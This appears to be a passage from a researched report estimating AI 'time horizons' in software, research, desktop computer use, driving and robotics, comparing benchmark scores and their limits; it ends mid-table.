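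The only horizon reported for a named model comes from indirect reporting. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology news site The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the same article, the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article gives neither a success rate nor a confidence interval for the work-week figure. If that figure refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of around 40 hours.

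A 40-hour horizon would fit the earlier measurements. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. This agreement makes the claim more credible, but the 12-hour starting point could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The reported figure is also well above what informed observers had expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Lee calculated in April that, if horizons doubled every six or seven months, agents would reach week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028.

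A 50% horizon of 40 hours would not make week-long software projects safe to delegate, because at a slope of 0.6 the agent's 80% horizon would be only about eight hours. METR's software tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents perform worse on tasks that lack them. The models did worse than people on the judgment tasks in METR's update, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeed on 46% of the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

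### Research measured in dollars

Time horizons are an awkward measure for research because research projects seldom have a clear end point. METR has therefore proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal improvements. An agent can often make the first small gains more cheaply, but its returns diminish as the budget grows, and beyond the expenditure horizon a person is better value.

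The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes in 82 recorded steps.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

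METR then gave six models the March 2026 version of the program, which volunteers had already heavily optimised, and let each run spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

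A budget of $3,300 would pay a person for about 22 hours at METR's assumed rate, so on this project the best of the six agents was better value than a person for up to about half a week of paid work. The apparent similarity to the horizons on the software suite may be a coincidence, because the expenditure horizon depends on prices as well as ability. If the agent became cheaper to run, its horizon would grow even if its ideas were no better. METR also regards its figure for the cost of human work as very uncertain, and a single competition that volunteers have already pursued for two years may be harder to improve on than most research projects.

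The study does measure progress that a pass mark would miss. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8 would both have failed a task that required a 5% improvement, although only one of them made any real progress. METR has since used a constrained version of the speedrun to evaluate new models. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) used this version as one of five tasks to evaluate how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic.

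### Mathematics has results but no comparable horizon

METR's regular measurements do not include mathematics, and the only mathematics in its 2025 comparison was contest problems. AI systems have since solved research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from Epoch AI, and open questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI has also released manuscripts of mathematical results produced by one of its models. These results lack the information needed to calculate a time horizon, so they do not establish that horizons have reached weeks or months.

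FrontierMath comes closest to supporting a time-horizon estimate for research mathematics, because its problems have known answers that a program can check. Researchers could in principle time mathematicians on these problems and fit the usual curve of AI success rate against human completion time. The result would depend heavily on whom they timed. A specialist who knows the right technique might solve a problem in an afternoon, while an equally able mathematician from another field might first need weeks of reading. This choice already had a large effect on METR's horizons for school contests, and it would matter more for research problems, which far fewer people can solve.

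Open problems have no human completion time. METR's correction for failed human attempts cannot estimate one, because it would mean dividing by a success rate of zero. The time mathematicians have spent on a problem is a poor substitute. Some problems have remained unsolved despite decades of work by many people, while others are open mainly because few people have tried them. An AI system that solves a neglected problem may have done something that would take the right specialist a day.

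The number of attempts matters as much as the human time. METR counts an agent's failures as well as its successes, but people select which successful proofs to publish, often without reporting how many other problems the system tried or how many attempts it made at this one. If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 45 attempts. The problem would still be far beyond the system's 50% horizon, because each attempt has a 95% chance of failing.

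The 44 failures may not matter much for mathematics, because the one correct proof is as good as any other, but the person who wants the result has to be able to recognise it. If a program can check the proofs, the failures use up only computing time. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. An informal manuscript counts as a claimed success until expert readers have checked it. Verification can therefore take much longer than producing the manuscript, whereas METR can score most of its software tasks automatically as soon as a run ends.

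Measuring a time horizon for research mathematics would require problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, with a record of how long each solution took, including time spent on failed approaches. Agents would have to attempt every problem the same number of times, and the researchers would have to report every attempt. The test would still leave out unsolved problems, which attract the most attention when an AI system solves one.

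## Desktop and web use in 2026

In early 2025, the best agents completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's two-minute desktop tasks. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of them, but only 20.6% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours. Together, these scores suggest a 50% time horizon of 15 to 20 minutes on desktop tasks. Newer models' scores suggest horizons of half an hour to a little over an hour. Software horizons have grown about as fast, so the gap METR found between the two in 2025 has probably narrowed little, if at all.

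### The two-minute tasks

OSWorld-Verified is the version of the OSWorld benchmark that its developers now maintain. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on it, well above the 72% that people scored on the original tasks, but those people were new to the applications, and a skilled office worker would presumably do better.

Other models had similar scores. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 78.4%, and R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%. By August, the top entry in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had scored 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on that leaderboard without reading the page structure or running code.

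OSWorld scores are now too high to separate models well. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld, practically the same as Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 does much better on longer tasks. To study how agents reach their results, Dong also divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge which ones an agent met. Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, which is not directly comparable with its OSWorld score. Dong's closer analysis also found misplaced clicks and irrelevant actions that a check of the final result can miss.

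### How OSWorld 2.0 tests longer work

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, developed OSWorld 2.0 with support from Snorkel AI, an AI data company. The benchmark has 108 workflows in fields such as finance, research, engineering and video editing. The median workflow takes a skilled person 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab wanted workflows that are long because their steps depend on one another, so it rejected tasks that only repeat one operation or string unrelated ones together.

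In one workflow, the agent has to claim the costs of a conference trip. It reads the reimbursement rules, finds the flight and hotel receipts in an email inbox and checks the amounts against bank records. It has to look up the employee number in an earlier claim because the instruction and emails don't include it. One hotel receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total, and the agent has to pick the total. In one run, an agent took 493 steps and submitted the claim, but earned only 76% of the points because it got the location for the daily allowance wrong and some images were missing.

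About 90% of the workflows came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, took ideas from online discussions and their own work, and then built the files and the scoring. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of the 31 websites involved so that every agent faces the same pages. Some workflows send the agent new messages while it is working. In others, a language model simulates a user who can supply missing information if the agent asks.

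Before accepting a workflow, XLANG Lab had a coding agent test the scoring, two people complete the workflow, and several leading agents attempt it. The reviewers looked for ways to earn points without doing the work and for correct solutions that the scoring would reject.

Each workflow averages about 27 checkpoints. The scoring covers only the final state of the computer, so an agent can take any route to the result. Mengqi Yuan, one of the developers, explained in a talk published by Snorkel AI that important and difficult checkpoints carry more weight. For example, getting right the information on which the whole task depends earns much more than entering a name correctly. Programs check most of the results. A language model judges the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score and no more than half of the score in any one workflow.

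### Complete and partial success

The binary score counts a workflow as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Opus 4.8 had the best results in XLANG Lab's paper, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%, respectively. Both models used their highest reasoning settings, could issue several actions at once and had up to 500 steps.

Opus 4.8's unfinished workflows earned about 43% of the available points on average. Completed workflows contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, and the other 79.4% of workflows contribute the remaining 34.2. Most failed attempts therefore missed more than the last checkpoint.

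Failed attempts also raise the cost of each completed workflow. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed workflow. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or just under $200 per completed workflow. Anyone using these agents for real work would also have to find out which attempts had succeeded.

Newer models do much better. The table combines XLANG Lab's results with later ones from Steel.dev, which collects benchmark scores, and Vellum, a software company whose blog repeats Anthropic's figures for three Anthropic models.

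| Model | Who ran the test | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
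| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | None listed | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | None listed | 72.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the workflows in Snorkel AI's test and 39.6% in Anthropic's table, a larger gap than the one between many of the models. XLANG Lab released a revised set of tasks in August, and according to Steel.dev, Anthropic made further changes to the tasks and grading for its test of Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Google used only an offline subset of the tasks. When Yutori compiled its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) in September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, so it is of little help in comparing the results.

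The top score is uncertain. The best agent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard completes 44% of the workflows, and Snorkel AI's account of Yuan's talk reports a score above 45% for Fable 5.1, several points higher than Anthropic's figure. The best agents of autumn 2026 probably complete between 30% and 45% of the workflows in full. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by about two workflows out of 108.

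The completion rates missing from the binary column cannot be inferred from the partial scores. Fable 5 and Sai, an agent from the company Simular, have almost identical partial scores of 72.9% and 73.0%, but Fable 5 completes 36.1% of the workflows in full and Sai only 28.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as state of the art on computer use, but the model's partial score of 72.6% is compatible with either completion rate.

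IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The result is weak evidence about desktop use because only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool, according to XLANG Lab.

### Completion by length of task

Two annotators each estimated how long every workflow takes a person, giving a range such as 10 to 30 minutes. XLANG Lab used the midpoint of each range, and took the geometric mean of the two midpoints when the annotators differed. It then sorted the workflows into five groups and calculated binary scores for four models.

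| Human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Completion rates fall as workflows get longer, but the groups are too small to show exactly how. GPT-5.5 completed six of the 25 shortest workflows and four of the 24 in the middle group. None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest. A logistic curve fitted to GPT-5.5's results predicts only about one success among those 17, so its score of zero could easily be due to chance rather than a hard limit.

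The best of the four models failed three quarters of the shortest workflows, which take a person less than 45 minutes. By contrast, an agent with a 12-hour horizon on software and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 95% of 25-minute software tasks.

XLANG Lab also compared how difficult the workflows are for people and for agents. It counted a workflow as easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%. Only 11.1% of the workflows that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning the average score was below 30%. Among workflows that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. XLANG Lab concluded that trends in software time horizons carry over only partly to computer use, because a task can be hard for an agent for reasons unrelated to its length. For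 example, a person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent may miss it because it clicks where the pop-up was in its last screenshot.

This finding rests on very few tasks. Judging from the percentages, only nine workflows were easy for people. For agents, one of these was easy, four were of medium difficulty and four were hard. Two of the five models also had overall partial scores of about 22%, which made an average above 70% difficult to reach. Even so, the strongest models' low scores on the 25 shortest workflows support the same conclusion.

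### A rough time horizon for desktop use

The horizons in this part are rough estimates calculated from published scores. No model in the table above completed half of the workflows in any group, so the results do not directly show the models' 50% horizons. The estimates use METR's 2025 method for overall scores, with β = 0.6.

In the simplest version, every workflow takes the median time of 96 minutes. Opus 4.8's odds of failure are 79.4 to 20.6, or about 3.85 to 1. At a slope of 0.6, the workflows are ln(3.85)/0.6, or 2.25, doublings longer than its horizon. Halving 96 minutes 2.25 times gives a horizon of about 20 minutes.

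A better version accounts for the spread in human times. It assigns typical lengths of 25, 65, 110, 150 and 230 minutes to the five groups in the table above, then finds the horizon at which the average predicted score matches the actual score.

| Model and binary score | Every workflow at 96 minutes | Workflows spread over five lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 13.0% | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
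| Claude Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's test, 31.4% | 39 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's test, 41.7% | 65 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Best agent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, 44% | 73 minutes | 62 minutes |

The original OSWorld can be used to check these estimates. If every task there takes two minutes, Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% implies a horizon of about 13 minutes. If every task takes 155 seconds, the median after METR's correction for failed human attempts, the horizon is 17 minutes. The same calculation gives 9 to 12 minutes for GPT-5.5. Each model's horizon is therefore similar on the two benchmarks, even though the other benchmark's tasks take 48 times as long.

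This agreement also supports the assumed slope, because the short and long tasks give similar horizons for Opus 4.8 only at slopes between about 0.5 and 0.6. At a slope of 1.2, its horizon would be about 5 minutes based on the short tasks and 44 minutes based on the long ones. At 0.3, the short tasks would give 85 minutes and the long ones 4. Fitting a curve to the results by length gives a slope of about 0.6 for GPT-5.5 and 0.5 for Opus 4.7, close to METR's average for software. Opus 4.8's drop from 83.5% to 20.6% is therefore roughly what would be expected from a software curve for tasks 48 times as long, and does not by itself show that agents are especially weak at long desktop work.

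The agreement does not hold for newer models. Opus 5's score on the original OSWorld still implies a time horizon of 13 to 17 minutes, while its scores on OSWorld 2.0 imply at least half an hour. One possible reason is that the remaining failures on the two-minute tasks come from awkward interfaces or faulty scoring and have little to do with task length. The longer workflows give better estimates for these models because scores on them are closer to 50%, where the assumed slope affects the result less.

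Several other errors could shift the estimates:

- With only 108 workflows, chance alone could put Opus 4.8's true score anywhere between about 13% and 28%, which corresponds to horizons of 11 to 33 minutes.
- The human times are estimates for skilled users, whereas METR times professionals who are new to a project. If newcomers took longer over the same workflows, the desktop horizons would be longer.
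- The developers deliberately looked for difficult work. They discarded tutorials that an agent could complete from background knowledge, for instance, which makes the horizons shorter than they would be on typical office tasks.
- Agents could also write code and run commands, and GPT-5.5 did so in most workflows. The estimates therefore describe work on a desktop computer, some of which the agents did without using the graphical interface.

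### The gap with software

METR measured a software time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The same model's score of 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified implies a desktop horizon of 15 to 20 minutes, about 50 to 60 times shorter. The gap could be larger, because 16 hours is a lower bound.

For autumn 2026, software and desktop horizons can only be compared across different models. If GPT-6 Astra's software horizon is about 40 hours, as press reports suggest, it is roughly 33 to 77 times as long as the desktop horizons estimated above for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and the best agent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. METR's range for early 2025 was 40 to 100 times. These ranges overlap heavily, so the gap may have narrowed slightly or stayed the same.

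Desktop and software horizons have grown at similar rates. The best agents' scores in early 2025 implied a desktop horizon of a little under two minutes, and the estimates for 2026 imply that it has since doubled every three and a half to five months. Software horizons have doubled about every four months. METR also concluded in 2025 that the rates were similar, but on much weaker evidence, because it had no results for longer desktop tasks.

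Desktop agents' delay in matching software time horizons may have shortened a little from METR's estimate of about two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a software horizon of one hour in February 2025. On the more favourable estimates, desktop agents reached an hour in about September 2026, some 19 months later. If Snorkel AI's test of Opus 5 is the better guide, they had not yet reached an hour, and the delay has hardly changed.

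With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a desktop horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Its chance of completing a 40-hour desktop project would be about 4%. The 4% figure is an extrapolation, because the longest workflow in OSWorld 2.0 takes at most about six hours.

### Other platforms, live websites and repetitive work

These estimates come only from Linux. *OS-Omni* (2026) tests agents on six platforms (Windows, Ubuntu Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web), with 48 tasks on each and 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. Programs check the final state, including lasting changes to accounts, shopping carts, budgets and calendars. *OS-Omni* concludes that agents are still "far from platform-robust", especially when they have to keep track of changing information over a long task. A time horizon measured on one system may therefore be too long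 for another.

In OSWorld 2.0, 62 of the 108 workflows require a browser. In one that Snorkel AI describes, the agent has to buy two adjacent concert seats. Two available seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but the page's code shows that they are not. The agent has to notice the conflict and decide which source to trust. Because the benchmark uses private copies of websites, agents avoid some difficulties of the real web, such as changing layouts and measures that block automated visitors.

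Browser Use, which develops software for web agents, runs a benchmark of 100 tasks on live websites. The tasks involve searching, filling in forms, downloading files and combining information from several sites. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of them, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5, at about $7 per completed task. The company tested the models with its own software, and the margin of error with 100 tasks is about eight points. Time horizons can't be calculated from these success rates without data on how long the tasks take people, so there is much less evidence about horizons on live websites than on desktop work.

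OSWorld 2.0 excludes purely repetitive tasks, but 43 of its workflows require the agent to keep many rows, records or edits consistent. Opus 4.7 completed 11.6% of these and GPT-5.5 14.0%, close to their overall scores on the benchmark. In one such workflow, MiniMax M3 identified the right group of job applicants but delivered only one of their CVs.

Binary scoring penalizes this kind of work especially heavily. An agent that copies each invoice correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of copying 100 invoices without an error, even though each invoice takes a person only a minute or two. Checking each invoice and redoing the failures would solve most of the problem. This does not work for the expense claim, where a wrong amount taken from a receipt early on carries through to the form, the attachments and the final submission.

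## Driving and robots

METR based its time horizon for driving on the average time between human interventions, because a drive leaves no finished product for a program to check. By this measure, volunteers' records suggest that Tesla's supervised driving system had a 50% horizon of about six hours in mid-2025 and 34 hours in mid-2026. Robots that handle objects are much further behind. Companies have shown them doing connected household tasks lasting four minutes to an hour, but there is little evidence of how often they succeed.

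### From interventions to a time horizon

Suppose a car needs help once every k hours on average and is equally likely to need it in any minute of driving. Divide a drive of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of needing help in any one interval is about t/(nk), so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − t/(nk))^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

P(no intervention in t hours) = exp(−t/k)

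The probability is one half when t = k · ln 2, or about 0.69k, which METR used as the 50% horizon.

For example, Fortune (2025) reported in July that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) had a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over. The FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteers record their drives, counts it as critical if the driver took over for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop at a red light. METR assumed that half the distance was in cities at 30 miles an hour and half on highways at 60. At those speeds, 170 city miles take 5 hours 40 minutes and 170 highway miles take 2 hours 50 minutes, so k is 8.5 hours and the horizon is 5.9 hours.

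A driving horizon means something different from a software horizon because it is based on an assumed constant failure rate. The thirtieth hour of driving is treated as no harder than the first, and little that happened in the first hour matters by then. Thirty hours of driving are therefore more like processing a large batch of invoices than debugging a complex system.

### What the 2025 estimate left out

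METR's driving data came from the same tracker, which combines surveys with records from two apps. A horizon of about 100 minutes, roughly what Kwa's preliminary chart showed, would mean an intervention about every 96 miles. The horizon in the worked example is more than three times as long. METR refers to disengagements in general, so it may have included non-critical ones, such as a driver taking over because the car was in the wrong lane.

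Volunteers are not a random sample of drivers, and METR notes that people may use Tesla's FSD only in conditions they know it can handle. METR thought it was a bigger problem that it had no comparable data from Waymo, because Waymo's driverless taxis were probably far ahead of Tesla. The slow growth METR found therefore describes one company's product and may not hold for the best self-driving cars.

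### Supervised Teslas in 2026

FSD still requires the driver to watch the road at all times. Roth's personal blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* analyses the tracker's data up to June 2026. Version 14 averaged about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, compared with 395 for version 13. At METR's assumed speeds, those distances correspond to horizons of about 34 hours and 7 hours.

An early release of version 14 had appeared to average 9,300 city miles, but that figure came from a few drives and fell as more drivers sent in data. Roth's trend line doubles every 0.97 years, compared with about 20 months in METR's study. Roth's line uses only six data points and gives the most weight to recent versions, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

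Drivers' habits can distort the data in both directions. Tesla displays "streaks" of driving without a disengagement, and InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes owners who let the car make minor mistakes to keep a streak alive. According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), many owners, annoyed by a menu asking why they had taken over, just pressed "Critical".

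Tesla began releasing version 15 in November and claims a 25-fold improvement in the critical intervention rate. The same improvement on the tracker's figure for version 14 would mean about 49,000 miles between critical disengagements. But *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it is comparing the new version with.

Tesla also publishes collision rates. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* summarises the company's October report, which counts 1,579 major collisions (those in which an airbag or another restraint deploys) in 9.48 billion miles, or one every 6 million miles. Teslas that people drove themselves, with active safety features on, had one every 2 million miles. No outside body has audited these figures.

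Combining Tesla's figures with the tracker's data gives roughly 3,000 critical disengagements for every major collision. The ratio is approximate because the two sources cover different drivers. Even so, the car and its driver together achieve the low collision rate, so it is weak evidence of how long the car could drive alone.

### Test cars and driverless taxis

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the 2025 reports by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives the averages for three companies. The horizons in the last column are calculated assuming 30 miles an hour for the test cars and METR's mix of speeds for Tesla.

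| Cars | Event | Average distance | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD version 14, owner supervising | Critical disengagement | 1,950 miles | 34 hours |
| Nuro test cars | Disengagement | 646 miles | 15 hours |
| Waymo test cars | Disengagement | 19,234 miles | 440 hours |
| Zoox test cars | Disengagement | 60,682 miles | 1,400 hours |

The rows do not rank the companies, because Zoox's average is based on only 20 disengagements, and companies may test on different roads and give their safety drivers different instructions. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says that the state does not intend the reports for comparing companies. California also does not require disengagement reports for commercial services that have moved beyond testing, and the state proposes to replace the reports with other measures, such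 as hard braking and cars that get stuck.

For driverless cars, the best data are therefore on crashes. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles (one every 1.5 million miles), regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 (one every 265,000 miles) for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and published the list of reports so that others could check the result. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The crash rates also don't show how often a car needed help from a remote worker.

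Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 incidents in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September, or about one every 83,000 miles. Monitored robotaxis had previously crashed about once every 55,000 miles, according to *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs). These counts include minor incidents, so they cannot be compared with Waymo's injury rate. At Waymo's rate, 2 million miles would produce only one or two injury crashes, too few to show which company's cars are safer.

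Tesla's own mileage figures suggest that its driverless cars now crash less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. In July, Tesla reported more than 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counts nine incidents from May to July, or about one every 42,000 miles driven by then. The other 15 occurred over roughly 1.6 million further miles, or about one every 107,000. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" holds only if none of the first nine counts as notable.

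Some of these cars still needed a person to drive them, so an empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car is working unaided. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after the company began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself.

### How long robots can work unaided

RLBench, which simulates a robot arm, was the only benchmark in METR's 2025 study that tested handling objects. METR showed the resulting time horizon only on a chart. The estimate is weak because it is based on the length of demonstrations rather than timed human work.

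The duration of a robot's movements is a poor guide to how long a person would take to do the same task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by Grid Robotics, cites a test in which AI coding agents controlling a real robot arm took about 30 minutes to do tasks that take a person 20 seconds. The survey recommends reporting the robot's time, and any human help it received, separately from the time a person needs for the task.

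Most current benchmarks test short tasks. RoboDojo, for example, allows 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion per task. Reported success rates for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo range from 22% to 85%, depending on the harness and the rules. On two broader benchmarks, the same model completed 19% of tasks (RobotWorld) and 23% (RoboQuest). Most of these results come from recent preprints, and Grid Robotics has not reproduced them.

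Many simulations also pause while the model thinks, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue. Embodied First Exam, a benchmark that can run either way, included 54 tasks in changing surroundings. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of them with pauses and 17 without. In RT-Safe, a driving simulation, eight models completed 19.8% of difficult routes safely when the simulation paused for them, but only 0.7% when it kept running.

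Real robots do best on short tasks that they repeat. The survey cites a claim by the company Sunday that its robot folds laundry in unfamiliar homes with 99.1% success. As with copying invoices, folding laundry all day would not show that the robot can manage a single day-long task.

Emptying and reloading a dishwasher is a connected task, because the robot has to put away the clean dishes before it can load the dirty ones. Figure AI has reported a robot doing this in four minutes. Dyna Robotics has reported an hour-long workflow in a laundry room. A robot in a simulated kitchen carried out tasks for more than three hours with no reset of its memory or surroundings. The survey gives no success rates for these three cases, so they show only that a robot managed each one at least once, which is not enough to estimate a 50% horizon.

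Grid Robotics concludes that robots can complete single tasks in unstructured places but have only begun to manage workflows, in which several tasks depend on one another. None of the benchmarks it reviewed tests a workflow with shared resources and deadlines, or a job that lasts for days, so there is almost no evidence about how robots would handle a week-long project.

### What software has and the physical world lacks

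The survey attributes much of agents' success in software to four conditions. Agents can read and change the state of their environment directly as text. Programs can check the results quickly. There are decades of public code to learn from. Developers can easily copy an environment, reset it and run thousands of attempts at once. Computer use mainly weakens the first condition by replacing text with pixels and clicks, while physical work weakens all four.

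A robot has to estimate the state of the world from cameras and other sensors, which may not reveal an object's weight or how firmly the robot is gripping it. Its actions are also less certain than a typed command, because the gripper can close exactly as instructed and still miss a cup. Checking the result can add further errors, because AI models that judge robots' work from images tend to report success when the evidence is unclear.

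Collecting robot data and running practice attempts also take a lot of time and work. For one large dataset, DROID, 50 people spent a year collecting about 350 hours of robot activity. After each practice attempt, someone or something has to put the objects back. Simulation avoids this work where its physics is accurate enough, and a simulated four-legged robot can learn to walk on rough ground in about 20 minutes. Simulation is much less reliable for soft objects, fluids and some kinds of contact.

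Robots face difficulties that have no close equivalent in a command-line shell. A robot that breaks a glass cannot undo the damage the way a software agent can often restore an earlier version of a file. Its motors also heat up and wear out, so the same command can produce a different movement later in the day.

Driving is a partial exception, since Tesla's cars cover billions of miles a year and supply far more data than any robot arm. This may partly explain why cars have longer horizons than household robots, but driving and household work differ in many other ways. Robots also lack all four conditions, so their short tasks cannot show which condition matters most.

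### Which figures compare with software horizons

The 34-hour estimate for supervised Teslas is roughly comparable to a software horizon, because both are measured in hours of human work at 50% success. But it measures how reliably the car makes a stream of short decisions, so it is not evidence that an AI system could follow a plan over a working week. The horizons for test cars have the same limitation, and they also depend on each company's reasons for taking over control of the car.

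Crash rates should not be converted into time horizons. Applying the formula to injury crashes would give human drivers a horizon of about 6,000 hours, which reflects how safely they drive, not how long a task they can complete. Robots that handle objects have no reliable horizon yet. Calculating one requires both a success rate and a human completion time for the same tasks, but the survey's results give either a success rate without a human time or a duration without a success rate.

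## Whether the gap is an effect of measurement

Known measurement errors could shrink a 50-fold gap between software and desktop horizons to roughly tenfold, but they are unlikely to remove it. There are still serious objections to comparing the two. A time horizon is meaningful only where the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for an agent, and researchers have timed people differently in almost every field. They have also tended to choose tasks that are easy to run and score.

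### When human time predicts success

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a time horizon to measure ability. First, the tasks must resemble real work. Second, one number for each task's difficulty and one for each agent's ability must be enough to predict success. Third, human time must have the same meaning from task to task. Fourth, human time must predict difficulty. Fifth, each doubling of human time must add about the same amount of difficulty at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian test only the last two, on METR's software tasks, and assume the rest. All five would have to hold in both domains for their time horizons to be compared.

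In METR's 2025 comparison, human time predicted success very well on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Success fell steeply from the easy problems to the hard ones. For the slope to match the one on METR's own suite, the hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as the easy ones, but Kwa estimated that they take five times as long. METR suspects that hard contest problems are also harder in ways unrelated to length.

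Video questions were at the other extreme. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the result was compatible with no effect. According to METR, this is because the questions stay short however long the video is, so answering them does not take more steps.

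A low slope β makes a horizon unstable, because a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. The table covers four slopes. The third column gives an agent's success rate on tasks as long as its old 50% horizon after that horizon has doubled.

| Slope β | Example | Success rate after one doubling | 80% horizon compared with 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
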